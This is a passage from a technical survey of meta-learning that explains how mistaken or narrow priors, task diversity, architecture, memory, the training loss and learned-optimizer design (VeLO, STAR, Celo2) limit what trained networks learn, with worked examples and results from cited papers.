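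These calculations assume that the network learned about the rare task. If the outer loop draws 100,000 coins, there is a 90% chance that it never draws a one-in-a-million coin. Even if a rare task does come up, it may influence the weights too little for the network to learn it. Tong and colleagues make this point about rare instructions, which they suggest may in effect be absent from training. A trained network may therefore treat a small prior probability as zero.

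### When decisions come early

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* that the usual reassurance about mistaken priors is of little use for short tasks. The reassurance is that a learner will eventually act as well as if its prior had been correct, as long as the prior gives the truth any probability at all (a "grain of truth"). A delay of 38 tosses does not matter to a learner that will see a million, but a news site recommending articles to a new reader may have only a few suggestions before the reader leaves.

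They calculate how much reward a mistaken prior can cost a learner that uses Thompson sampling, which draws a guess from its posterior and takes the best action under that guess. Let H be the number of decisions, and B the largest possible gap in average reward between two actions. Let ε be the total variation distance between the true prior and the learner's, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Then

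lost reward ≤ 2H²εB

The number of decisions appears twice because an early mistake can have lasting effects. At each step, the wrong prior changes the learner's choice with probability at most 2ε on average. Over H steps, the chance that it changes the course of the task is at most 2Hε, and if it does, the learner can lose up to B on each of the H steps.

With ten decisions, rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. With ε = 0.05, the bound reaches 10, which guarantees nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct cases, with many more actions than decisions, in which the actual loss is about H²ε/2. In those cases, doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the loss as long as ε is much smaller than 1/H, and the advantage of having more data appears only in longer tasks.

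Simulations show that an error in one part of a prior can be enough to hurt performance. In each task, the learner had ten pulls on six slot machines whose payouts rose and fell together in two groups of three. One version estimated only each machine's average payout from earlier tasks and assumed that the machines were independent. It soon beat a learner with a fixed wrong prior, but levelled off well below a learner with the correct prior because ten pulls were too few to make up for the missing correlations. Another version also estimated the correlations and, after 5,000 exploratory tasks, came close to the correct prior's performance.

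The learner must also collect the data that could overwhelm its prior. In the previous section, the agent with two pulls never tried the unknown machine, so no number of such tasks would have corrected its belief. A value learner that acts on its first guess about a user could have the same problem.

### Inputs that meta-training never produced

The training loss does not constrain a network's forecasts on histories that never occur in training. Suppose a network trained on heads and tails receives a third symbol, for a coin that landed on its edge. It will still output a forecast, but that forecast will depend on the architecture and on chance details of training. The same applies to a sequence longer than any in training.

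An unfamiliar input can harm more than one forecast, because it may put the network's memory into a state that never arose in training. *VariBAD* (2019) introduced a meta-reinforcement learning method that explicitly infers the current task. According to the paper, in unfamiliar environments this inference will likely be wrong and the agent's policy will likely be unable to interpret the changed posterior, so correcting the posterior alone would not be enough.

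Genewein and colleagues deliberately used inputs the networks had never seen. In addition to real tosses, they optimized "soft" prefixes, which are lists of numbers that correspond to neither heads nor tails. A soft prefix of six steps made both kinds of network predict optimally for a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. None of the 64 possible sequences of six real tosses did as well. The soft prefix changed the network's memory more than six real tosses could, so the ordinary Bayesian calculation does not describe its effect. Yet even soft prefixes of 25 steps failed to prepare the networks for the two-coin collection, so using unfamiliar inputs did not remove every limit of the learned rule.

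A model may also handle a new input well. Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B between 1 and 50 examples of three-digit addition with the wrong symbol. When every example used × for addition, the probabilities the model gave to the correct digits stabilized with more examples. When the symbol changed at random between ×, / and −, the probabilities kept fluctuating even after many examples. Their theory predicts this difference, but the training distribution doesn't determine how the model extends what it learned to instructions never paired with the task in training, so the prediction depends on an assumption about this. They also acknowledge that they can't know whether the model's training text ever used × for addition.

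### More training tasks

The 70% ceiling in the coin example applies to the ideal predictor. A transformer trained on a long list of tasks can end up with a broader prior, which can help it with new tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They drew a list of eight-entry weight vectors from a Gaussian distribution and trained a transformer on noisy linear regression problems that used only those vectors, with up to 16 examples per problem. They then tested the transformer on fresh vectors from the same Gaussian.

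They compared the transformer with two exact solutions. The first has the list as its prior. Its estimate is a weighted average of the listed vectors,

ŵ = Σᵢ cᵢwᵢ, with cᵢ ∝ exp[−Eᵢ / (2σ²)]

where Eᵢ is the total squared error of vector wᵢ on the examples so far and σ² is the noise variance. It does as well as possible on the training tasks and badly on vectors far from any on the list. The other solution is ridge regression, which is optimal for the whole Gaussian.

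With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the solution based on the list of those tasks and failed on new ones. With longer lists, it moved towards ridge regression. More training on the same list brought the transformer closer to the list-based solution if the list was shorter than a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Above that threshold, more training brought it closer to ridge regression, even though the list-based solution has a lower training loss.

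The threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller transformer, and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered it. When Raventós and colleagues increased the number of entries in each vector from 8 to 32, the threshold rose only about fourfold, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that number. The transformer therefore did not need training tasks close to every possible new one.

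The "non-Bayesian" in the paper's title means non-Bayesian with respect to the list of training tasks, since ridge regression is itself Bayesian when the prior is the Gaussian. The new tasks came from the same Gaussian as the list, so tasks much like them could have appeared in training. The experiment does not test what happens when training leaves out a whole region of tasks.

### More varied training tasks

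Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, left a region of tasks out of training. Their tasks were linear functions with ten-entry weight vectors of length one, so each task was a point on the unit sphere in ten dimensions. Training tasks came from a cap around one pole. A half-angle of 15° gives a small cap, 90° a hemisphere and 180° the whole sphere. They trained a transformer for each of 12 caps, with 50 examples per problem, and tested it on tasks from 5°-wide bands at increasing distances from the pole.

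Transformers trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, including 175° from the pole. Goddard and colleagues explain that an exact Bayesian learner given a task outside its cap could at best settle on the nearest vector inside. The transformers did better than this when the cap's half-angle was 45° or more.

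When the examples included noise with variance 0.25, the change came at about 135°. A likely reason is that, without noise, ten examples determine the weights exactly. From then on, a general formula such as least squares makes no more training errors than a solution specialized for the cap. With noise, knowing the cap still improves predictions a little, so the specialized solution still has a lower training loss.

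A cap with an angle of 120° covers 75% of a sphere's area in three dimensions and about 94% in ten. The transformers therefore extended what they had learned to a fairly small missing region, though parts of it were far from any training task. The change came at 120° for tasks of different dimensions, including three, and for transformers with two, three or ten layers. It came at about 135° in a classification task, and at about 60° or 135° in non-linear regression, depending on how the researchers drew the parameters.

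Specialization also had a benefit. With only a few examples, transformers trained on small caps predicted tasks inside the cap better than least squares did, because they had the right prior for those tasks.

Goddard and colleagues varied both this measure of variety and the number of tasks. They trained 480 transformers, four for each combination of 12 cap sizes and 10 list lengths from 4 to 2,048 tasks, and counted a normalized error below 0.01 as success.

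| Training tasks | New tasks inside the cap | New tasks far outside the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Failure | Failure |
| Enough, from a small cap | Success | Failure |
| Enough, from a large cap | Success | Success |

The boundary of the last region ran diagonally, so the number of tasks needed depended on the size of the cap. The boundary's exact position depends on the 0.01 cut-off chosen. Overall, adding more similar tasks does not make up for a lack of variety.

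*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of which tasks a model can handle without having trained on them. Suppose the output depends only on the first input in some training tasks and only on the second in the others. Kwon and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer, given long enough prompts, also handles tasks that use both inputs. More generally, it can handle any task in the span of the training tasks, which is the set of all weighted sums of their weight vectors.

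Outside the span, its error does not go away. If the training tasks span q dimensions and the new tasks lie at an angle θ to that span, the expected squared error with long prompts is

q sin²θ + σ²

The first term is the average squared length of the part of the new weights outside the span. The model in effect treats that part as zero. For example, if a third input never mattered in training, the model ignores it no matter how many examples show its effect. Small GPT-2-style transformers behaved in much the same way.

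Being in the span of the training tasks does not guarantee success on a new task. Goddard and colleagues' smallest cap spans all ten dimensions, yet the transformer trained on it failed outside the cap. They also cite studies in which transformers failed on a new distribution of inputs, on a changed relation between inputs and outputs, and on tasks at right angles to the training tasks. Variety in training helps most when a new task differs in ways that were also varied during training.

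### Making unusual tasks more common

A designer who cannot cover every task could still make unusual ones more common. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, study heavy-tailed distributions, in which tasks far from the average are less rare than under a Gaussian. They prove a bound on how well an ideal Bayesian learner identifies a task θ* from T observations:

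identification error ≤ C ln[1/π(θ*)] / T + smaller effects of the prior and terms that do not depend on it

Here π(θ*) is the prior density at the true task, and C depends on the error measure. As in the coin example, the penalty for a rare task grows with the logarithm of its rarity. In a more general version of the theorem, the error does not vanish when the prior density is zero.

If a task is described by a single number that lies ten standard deviations from the average, ln(1/π) is about 51 under a Gaussian prior. Under a heavy-tailed Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, it is about 10, which reduces the number of observations required by this part of the bound to about a fifth. At 1.5 standard deviations, the Gaussian prior is slightly better, at 2.0 compared with 2.8.

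But heavy tails make it harder to learn the rule from a limited number of training tasks, since a few extreme tasks can dominate the training set. Another of their theorems bounds the gap between the error on training tasks and the error on new tasks from the same distribution. The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of training tasks. For a guarantee that fails at most once in 10,000 training runs, the bound also contains a factor of 100 for a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, compared with about 3 for one with ten. (Other parts of the bound also depend on the tails.)

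Both theorems give upper limits on error, so they do not by themselves prove that every real system faces this trade-off, but the experiments support it. With unlimited regression tasks, transformers trained on tasks drawn from a Gaussian did best when the test tasks were close to the training average, and those trained on heavier-tailed distributions did best when the test tasks were far from it. With few training tasks, the advantage of heavy tails on distant tasks disappeared. A designer with limited data therefore has to choose between learning common tasks reliably and adapting quickly to rare ones.

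### From regression to language models

In these experiments, the researchers know every training task, the amount of noise and the best possible prediction, so they can show that a network has moved beyond the Bayesian solution for its training tasks. They can also show that both the number and the variety of tasks contribute. But they cannot convert a threshold of 16,384 regression tasks, or a cap of 120°, into an amount of text. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks or measure their diversity. It is also hard to measure how far a user's request is from everything in the corpus.

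Large models may also have much broader priors than any of these toy networks. Genewein and colleagues consider an ideal predictor whose prior covers every computable process. A suitable prompt can make it approximate any other computable distribution, but the prompt may have to be very long. If large language models resemble this predictor even loosely, few tasks will have zero prior probability. In practice, success on an unusual task would then depend on how much evidence the task requires and whether the user supplies it.

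Tests on large models suggest that recognizing a new pattern is only part of the problem. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models with public weights often had trouble using new meanings defined in a prompt to predict the next word or complete a simple task, even when their internal activations encoded those meanings. The best closed reasoning models available in February 2026 were also unreliable on the task. The results resemble the second problem that *VariBAD* identified, in which an agent's beliefs change but its actions do not follow. They do not show whether models released since then have the same difficulty. Because the training data are unknown, they also cannot distinguish a low prior probability from an input that training never covered.

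## What do architecture, memory and the training loss add?

Networks trained on the same tasks can learn different update rules. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) gave three networks of similar size the same memory task. Each sequence listed 16 pairs of symbols, each a cue and its target, then repeated some of the cues for the network to supply the targets. A transformer got every target right. Mamba, a newer recurrent design whose inputs control what enters its memory, got 97.8% right. An LSTM got 0.5% right, about what guessing among 256 targets would give.

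The tasks set the same ideal for all three networks. How close a network comes to that ideal depends on its memory, the computation it can do in one pass and any symmetries built into it. The training loss instead determines what the ideal is.

### Memory

A rule needs only the counts of heads and tails to predict a coin's next flip. Statisticians call these counts a sufficient statistic. A rule that cannot store them will never learn to predict some coins, however long it trains.

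Suppose a network receives only the last five tosses and trains on coins of every bias. Its best forecast after k heads in those five tosses is (k + 1)/7, so it never forecasts more than 86% heads, even for a two-headed coin. The forecast also keeps fluctuating, however many tosses there have been. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the forecast is 86% about a sixth of the time, when all five tosses are heads, and 43% or lower about as often, when two or fewer are heads. The extra log loss, compared with always forecasting 70%, averages 0.08 bits per toss and doesn't shrink as the tosses continue, whereas the extra loss of a rule that counts all the heads and tails shrinks towards zero.

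*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a predictor without memory cannot match the Bayesian solution for a mixture of coins, however flexible it is otherwise. The argument extends to any fixed window, though a longer window should give a better approximation. Mikulik and colleagues' networks with short windows had this problem.

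Few problems can be summarized in just two counts. Li and Yang (2026), in *Learning to Infer*, point out that no fixed-size summary keeps all the relevant information for most statistical models. A recurrent network has to compress the past into a fixed number of activations, whereas a transformer can attend to every input in its window. In the cue-and-target task, which pair will matter is unknown until its cue returns, so the network has to store all 16 pairs.

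Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LSTMs can accumulate fixed counts but cannot retrieve an item by its content or follow a hidden state that changes over time. The claim about changing states looks too broad, since Genewein and colleagues' LSTMs tracked coins whose bias changed. Agarwal and colleagues used a harder test, in which each sequence began with a new description of how the hidden state behaved, and the network had to read and apply it.

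### Computation

A network also has to turn stored information into a prediction in a fixed number of steps. Ridge regression, the ideal rule for the regression tasks described earlier, requires solving a system of equations. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gave an early account of what a single attention layer can do instead.

An attention layer compares a query with a key at each position in the input, and adds up the values at those positions, weighted by how well the keys match. Standard transformers rescale the weights so that they are positive and sum to one. Von Oswald and colleagues left this step out, which makes the attention linear. If each key is an example's input xᵢ, each value is its output yᵢ, and the query is a new input x, then the layer computes

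constant × Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

Gradient descent gives the same formula. Take a linear model w·x that starts at w = 0 and has the loss (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)² on N examples. One step of size η moves the weights to (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for the new input becomes

w·x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)

When von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer on regression tasks, its weights matched this construction apart from a scaling factor. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that one gradient step is the best a single linear attention layer can do on linear regression data.

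The step size η is part of the trained weights, so meta-training fits it to the usual size of the inputs. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size of 0.4 gives a slope of 2. For (2, 4) and (4, 8), which lie on the same line, it gives a slope of 8. Ordinary least squares gives 2 in both cases. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their layer on inputs between −1 and 1, and its error rose sharply on larger ones, as did the error of gradient descent with the same step size. An engineer would reduce the step size for larger inputs, but this kind of rule can't because its weights are frozen.

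A stack of K linear attention layers can carry out K steps of gradient descent, and the trained stacks outperformed plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. They closely matched a variant of gradient descent that also shrinks the inputs in the directions where they vary most, so that one step size suits every direction better. With five layers, each with its own step size and amount of shrinking, the error was close to zero. Adding a transformer's ordinary feed-forward layers let the network take gradient steps on non-linear features of the input, which was enough to fit sine waves.

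Some layers may serve purposes other than learning. When inputs and outputs arrived as separate items in the sequence, a two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two. Its first layer seems to have copied each output next to its input, leaving only the second layer for learning.

These were small networks on noise-free regression problems, and standard attention matched gradient descent less closely than linear attention did. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their account to explain only part of in-context learning, but it shows how the number of layers can limit a learned rule even when every example is available to it.

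### Symmetry

The two counts are the same whatever order the tosses came in. A designer can build this symmetry into a network by encoding each observation separately and then taking the average or the maximum of the results. In meta-reinforcement learning, a network that ignores order can in theory still act optimally. Beck (2025), in *Representations in Zero-Shot Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, writes the posterior for a task M as

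P(M | history) ∝ P(M) Πₜ P(aₜ, rₜ, sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, M)

where each transition consists of a state sₜ, an action aₜ, a reward rₜ and the next state sₜ₊₁. Reordering the transitions leaves the product unchanged. An ordinary recurrent network can learn to ignore the order, but it has to learn this from the training tasks.

In two tests of long-term memory, a recurrent network did not learn the best policy in the training time allowed, while a network that averaged its encoded transitions did. Before training, the recurrent network's output depended more on recent transitions than on early ones, which makes it hard to learn from a clue seen long ago.

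In a navigation task called the Planning Game, however, the recurrent network learned faster than a network that took the maximum over past transitions. Beck traced this to an easy but inferior policy that searches every location in a fixed sequence and restarts after each goal. To follow it, the agent must know how far the search has gone. The maximum can record that the agent reached a goal, but not when. The recurrent network learned the fixed search early and then improved on it, so sensitivity to order helped during training even though the best final policy does not need it.

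To check this explanation, Beck hid the agent's location, which made the fixed search the best available policy. The recurrent network learned this search, but the order-invariant network did not.

Beck's own design, SplAgger, sends half of a recurrent network's outputs through a maximum and lets the other half bypass it. It matched or beat the alternatives in every environment, though the gains on two standard locomotion tasks were modest and each result came from only three training runs. How the network combines its observations is another source of bias. Without the recurrent part, the average worked better than the maximum when the agent had to estimate how often a signal appeared, but worse when it had to remember whether two signals had agreed.

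A network can ignore the order of past observations and still not be Bayesian. Suppose a rule gives heads a 50% chance on the first toss, 90% after a head and 50% after a tail. It ignores the order of past tosses because there is only one. But it gives heads-then-tails a probability of 5% and tails-then-heads 25%, so it fails the martingale test. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*, prove that several transformers designed for exchangeable data have this gap. In their experiments on synthetic data, transformers built to ignore the order of past observations were less accurate than ordinary ones.

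### Coins that change without warning

Order matters if the task can change partway through. Ten heads followed by ten tails suggest that the coin was swapped, while the same tosses in a mixed order suggest a fair coin. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 tosses in which the coin changed at unmarked moments. They drew each new coin's bias from Beta(0.5,0.5), which favours strongly biased coins. After a few surprising tosses, a good predictor has to weigh the chance that the coin has changed against the chance that the old coin produced an unusual run.

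A predictor that is given the times when the coin changes can count heads and tails and reset both counts at each change. Genewein and colleagues used this "oracle" as a lower limit on the error. Without that information, the exact Bayesian solution averages over all possible sets of change points, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This usually takes too much computation, but efficient algorithms exist for two of the four patterns they tested. Partition tree weighting (PTW) allows changes only at the midpoint of the sequence, the midpoints of its halves, and so on. LIN allows changes at any point, and its running time grows with the square of the sequence length.

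They compared five architectures: a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, a version of each with an added stack (a memory that the network reads from the top), and a transformer. They trained each from ten random starting points with log loss and tested it on 10,000 sequences.

| When the coin changes | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At regular intervals | Oracle | Networks quite reliably learned the timing and matched the oracle |
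| At the midpoint with probability 1/2, and if so, in the same way within each half | PTW | The best run of each architecture was near-optimal, except that the simple recurrent network was slightly worse |
| With probability 1/(2s) after s tosses of the current coin | LIN | Every run of every architecture matched LIN almost exactly |
| After a random number of tosses, with all lengths from 1 to 256 equally likely | LIN, which is not optimal here | Networks did better than LIN |

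The networks therefore reproduced the predictions of fairly elaborate algorithms without access to them. Architecture made little difference to the best runs but had more effect on how reliably training succeeded. The best stacks could hold only eight items, so those networks were probably not storing every toss.

Each network also inherited the assumptions of its training pattern. When Genewein and colleagues tested networks on random change points, those trained on the LIN pattern performed much like LIN. Those trained on the PTW pattern did slightly better than PTW. But among the better networks, those that had matched PTW most closely in training tended to do worst on random change points, so some of this robustness may have come from imperfect learning.

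All five architectures got worse on sequences longer than those in training. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 tosses, tested them on sequences of up to 4,096, and compared them with PTW set to the new length. The two LSTM versions did best and the simple recurrent network with a stack did worst. None of the recurrent networks failed completely.

Part of the decline comes from the learned prior. Under the PTW pattern, a change is most likely at toss 128 in a sequence of 256, but at toss 256 in a sequence of 512. On the longer sequences, most of the networks gave too little probability to a change at toss 256. In an example with no changes, the LSTM lost most of its accuracy around tosses 128 and 384, as if the training pattern had repeated. Networks trained on 32 tosses also did worse on shorter sequences, which a limit on memory would not explain.

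In the same example, the transformer's forecasts also became poor from toss 256 onwards, where its training sequences had ended. This looks more like a failure of the computation than a mistaken prior, although the evidence is only one sequence. More data can correct a mistaken prior but may make a failing computation worse, so the distinction matters for a system that learns from feedback over a long period.

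### The training loss

Suppose that, after some feedback, there is a 60% chance that a user wants 100-word answers and a 40% chance that they want 1,000-word answers. A network trained with squared loss outputs the posterior mean, 460 words, which suits neither preference. One trained with absolute loss outputs the median, 100 words. One trained with log loss to predict the preferred length outputs the whole distribution, 60% and 40%. The feedback may have led all three networks to the same posterior, but only the last output shows how uncertain the user's preference is.

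The mean minimizes expected squared loss because the derivative of E[(a − θ)²] with respect to the estimate a is 2(a − E[θ]), which is zero at a = E[θ]. Under absolute loss, raising the estimate slightly moves it away from every value below and towards every value above, so the best estimate is the median, with half the probability on each side. *Likelihood-Free Parameter Estimation with Neural Bayes Estimators* (2022) adds that a loss that penalizes every wrong answer equally gives the mode, the most probable value. According to *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024), other losses give other quantiles. For example, if underestimates are penalized nine times as heavily as overestimates, the network learns the 90th percentile.

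Li and Yang use these facts to train networks as statistical estimators. They draw parameters from a chosen distribution, simulate a dataset from each, and train the network with squared loss to recover the parameters. The ideal network outputs the posterior mean. They then ask when the posterior mean agrees with the maximum likelihood estimate. Maximum likelihood is a standard method that uses no prior and chooses the parameters that make the data most probable.

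The coins from earlier show why the two can agree. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the maximum-likelihood estimate is 0.70 and the posterior mean under Beta(20,20) is 0.54. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, they are 0.700 and 0.692. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tosses, while the random error of either estimate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so with enough data the gap is negligible compared with that error.

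For a trained network, Li and Yang prove a bound of the form

squared distance from maximum likelihood ≤ C × (W/M + ε² + 1/n² + optimization error)

leaving out logarithmic factors. W is the number of weights in the network, M the number of training tasks and ε the error with which the network can approximate the calculation. The squared error of maximum likelihood is itself of order 1/n, so the network matches it if every term in the brackets shrinks faster than that. For longer datasets, this requires a larger network and more training tasks.

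The theorem assumes a smooth model with a fixed number of parameters that the data can identify. The training distribution must also be smooth and lie within the range of parameters that the estimator allows. The guarantee holds on average over tasks from the training distribution, and Li and Yang note that the network may be less accurate for parameters that were rare in training.

In their experiments, the prior helped when data were scarce. In logistic regression with five coefficients and 250 observations, the network's squared error was about 32% lower than maximum likelihood's. With the largest samples, up to 8,000 observations, the network did worse, because its prior no longer helped and the errors left over from training were large compared with the random error in the data. These test tasks came from the training distribution, but the network also came closer than maximum likelihood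 to reference values on subsamples of real pulsar data.

Like the networks that predicted changing coins, an estimator trained on datasets of one size may be less accurate on much larger ones. Li and Yang suggest splitting a large dataset into blocks of the training size and averaging the estimates. The averaging works only if there are far fewer blocks than observations in each block, because it does not remove an error that all the blocks share. In an extreme case, if 700 of 1,000 tosses are heads and the Beta(20,20) rule estimates the bias separately from each block of ten, the average of its 100 estimates is still 0.54.

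## What do learned optimizers inherit from the tasks they were trained on?

Most of the rules described so far store what they learn in a network's activations and run for a few dozen steps. A learned optimizer changes another network's weights, often over many thousands of steps. It takes the task's loss as fixed, unlike some discovered reinforcement learning rules, which also define the objective.

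### From gradient to weight change

In *Practical Tradeoffs Between Memory, Compute, and Performance in Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2022) describe a simple design that several later optimizers build on. A small network with 197 weights takes in 39 numbers about one weight of the network being trained, and its output determines the change to that weight. The optimizer applies this same small network to each weight separately, so it can train a network of any size.

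Joseph, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-learning Optimizers for Communication-Efficient Learning*, adapted this design for training spread over several machines, and they list its inputs. These include the weight's current value, its gradient, three momentum terms (running averages of past gradients over shorter and longer periods) and a running average of the squared gradient. Others encode the number of steps so far, t, as tanh(t/x) for 11 values of x between 1 and 100,000. The small network turns the inputs into a direction d and a magnitude m, and the weight w changes by

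w ← w − 0.001 · d · exp(0.001 · m)

Adam, the most common hand-written optimizer for neural networks, uses much less information. It divides one momentum term by the square root of the average squared gradient and multiplies the result by a step size.

In the outer loop, Metz, Freeman and colleagues used the optimizer to train a small image classifier for 2,000 steps and took the average training loss over the run as the outer loss. Differentiating through thousands of steps gives very noisy gradients, so they used an evolution strategy instead. This method makes small random changes to the optimizer's weights, trains the classifier with each altered version, and moves the weights towards the changes that gave a lower loss.

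### How each choice becomes a bias

The length of the training runs affects the size of the steps. Suppose a single weight starts at a distance of 10 from its best value, and each batch of data pulls it towards a point that varies randomly around that value with variance 1. With a constant step size α, the expected squared distance after T steps is

100(1 − α)^(2T) + [α/(2 − α)] · [1 − (1 − α)^(2T)]

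The first term is what remains of the starting distance, and the second comes from noise. If the outer loop measures the squared distance after 10 steps, the best step size is about 0.34. That step size still leaves a squared distance of about 0.20 after 1,000 steps, whereas a step size of 0.0064 reduces it to 0.0035. Short runs favour large steps because they have few updates in which to reduce the starting distance.

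A learned optimizer can reduce its step size as training goes on, but it learns when to do so from the runs in meta-training. If those runs last 2,000 steps, the input tanh(t/10,000), where t is the step number, never exceeds 0.20. By step 50,000 of a longer run, the input is almost 1, a value the optimizer's small network never received in meta-training.

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) found several biases of this kind in *VeLO*, a much larger learned optimizer. The user tells VeLO how many steps to expect, and meta-training minimized the training loss at the end of the run. VeLO learned to reduce the loss sharply just before the end, and the loss may level off or rise earlier in the run. Every meta-training run also started from random weights. When VeLO took over a network that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss immediately rose sharply.

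VeLO was meta-trained on runs of up to 200,000 steps. On a network that predicts the energies of crystals, it did far better than a tuned baseline in runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but in runs of 200,000 steps or more it did worse than both the baseline and its own shorter runs.

The size of the training networks also matters. To save computation when training VeLO, Metz, Harrison and colleagues sampled quick tasks more often, and few of the training networks had even 25 million weights. VeLO fell behind tuned baselines on networks with more than about 500 million weights, including an image classifier with 650 million. On a language model with 8 billion weights, it was unstable and did worse than untuned Adafactor, a hand-written optimizer.

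The outer loss can use the data the network trains on or separate validation data, and the two can favour different optimizers. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) trained the same image classifier on ImageNet with several optimizers. Adam reached a much lower training loss than gradient descent with momentum (0.047 compared with 0.258) but a higher validation loss (1.94 compared with 1.69). An outer loss based on training data would therefore favour updates like Adam's, while one based on validation data would favour momentum. Both Metz, Freeman and colleagues and the VeLO team used training loss as the outer loss.

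### Keeping a learned update stable

Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, studied why learned optimizers often diverge on unfamiliar tasks. They used the noisy quadratic model, whose simplest case is the one-weight example above. The loss at each step is

ℓ(φ) = ½(φ − ξ)ᵀH(φ − ξ)

where φ contains the weights, ξ is the randomly placed minimum for the current batch, and the matrix H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The update combines a fixed step size α with a learned matrix P:

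φ ← φ − (αI + P)∇ℓ(φ)

With one weight, curvature h and a learned number p in place of P, each step multiplies the distance from the average minimum by 1 − (α + p)h, apart from noise. The distance does not grow if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

−α ≤ p ≤ 2/h − α

Harrison and colleagues prove a similar condition for many weights. The smallest eigenvalue of P must be at least −α, and the largest must be at most 2/λ − α, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches vectors in one of its characteristic directions. The theorem assumes that those of P are real.)

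The upper limit depends on the task's curvature. If α is zero and the optimizer learned p = 0.1 on tasks with curvature 10, the factor is 0 and one step reaches the minimum. On a new task with curvature 50, the factor is −4, so each step overshoots the minimum and quadruples the distance to it. A fixed step α helps meet the lower limit. With curvature 10, p = −0.03 and no fixed step, the weight moves uphill and the distance grows by 30% per step. With α = 0.05, the distance shrinks by 20% per step instead.

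Harrison and colleagues made three main changes to the 197-weight design. They added an ordinary descent step, based partly on Adam, to the learned update. This lowers the upper limit on P, so they also penalized large weights in the small network during meta-training. Finally, they divided the network's output by a running estimate of the gradient's size. In the quadratic model, this division replaces 2/λ in the upper limit with 2/√λ, which raises the limit from 0.04 to 0.28 at curvature 50 when α is zero.

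The new optimizer, STAR, has only six more weights than the original. Harrison and colleagues trained both on one small classifier of clothing images, in runs of 2,000 steps. They show results for four new tasks chosen from a larger set, and one of the four is a transformer with 175 times as many weights as the classifier. The original optimizer diverged on all four, while STAR continued to reduce the loss, provided the penalty on its weights had a suitable strength.

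Stability also makes meta-training easier. When an update is unstable, tiny changes to P have huge effects late in the run, and the outer loop's gradients become very noisy. In the quadratic model, a well-chosen α led to a near-optimal optimizer in under 1,000 outer-loop steps, while a poor one could take 100 times as many or fail. Harrison and colleagues acknowledge that always moving downhill may not be the best bias for neural networks, whose losses are not simple bowls.

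### From 4,000 TPU-months to a few GPU-hours

VeLO relied on large-scale meta-training, which took about 4,000 months of computing on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and covered image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers. On 83 small test tasks that resembled the training tasks, VeLO was always faster than Adam with a tuned step size, and more than four times as fast on about half. It also beat a variant of Adam whose settings had been chosen from 1,000 trials per task on more than 85% of the tasks.

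Rezk and colleagues found that VeLO did much worse on four larger tasks from the MLCommons benchmark, even though they left the hand-written optimizers at their default settings. VeLO had the lowest training loss only on a graph task, where it reached 0.0153 and Adam reached 0.0165. On ImageNet, its training loss was more than twice Adam's.

VeLO's designers presented it as needing no tuning, but Rezk and colleagues found that its results depended on the planned number of training steps they gave it. When this number matched the full time limit, VeLO missed the training target on a recommendation task. At 75% of that number, it reached this target but missed the one on a graph task.

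In February 2026, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, reported better scaling after only 4.5 GPU-hours of meta-training. Their four training tasks were to classify images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, in runs of 100 to 2,000 steps. The user sets the step size and its schedule, so the optimizer does not have to learn them. At each step, Celo2 also rescales its update for a whole block of weights:

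Δ ← Δ / rms(Δ)

where rms is the root mean square. If every output of the small network doubles, the update stays the same. For weight matrices, Celo2 adds a step called orthogonalization from Muon, a recent hand-written optimizer. This step makes the update about equally strong in every direction in which it acts.

Celo2 was stable on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than its training tasks, and reached a lower loss than tuned AdamW (Adam with a form of weight decay) and VeLO. On a 50,000-step ImageNet run, 25 times as long as any in meta-training, it reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. It roughly matched Muon on a language model with 124 million weights. Its validation loss was 3.368, or 3.3559 with an extra scaling factor borrowed from Muon, and Muon's was 3.3564.

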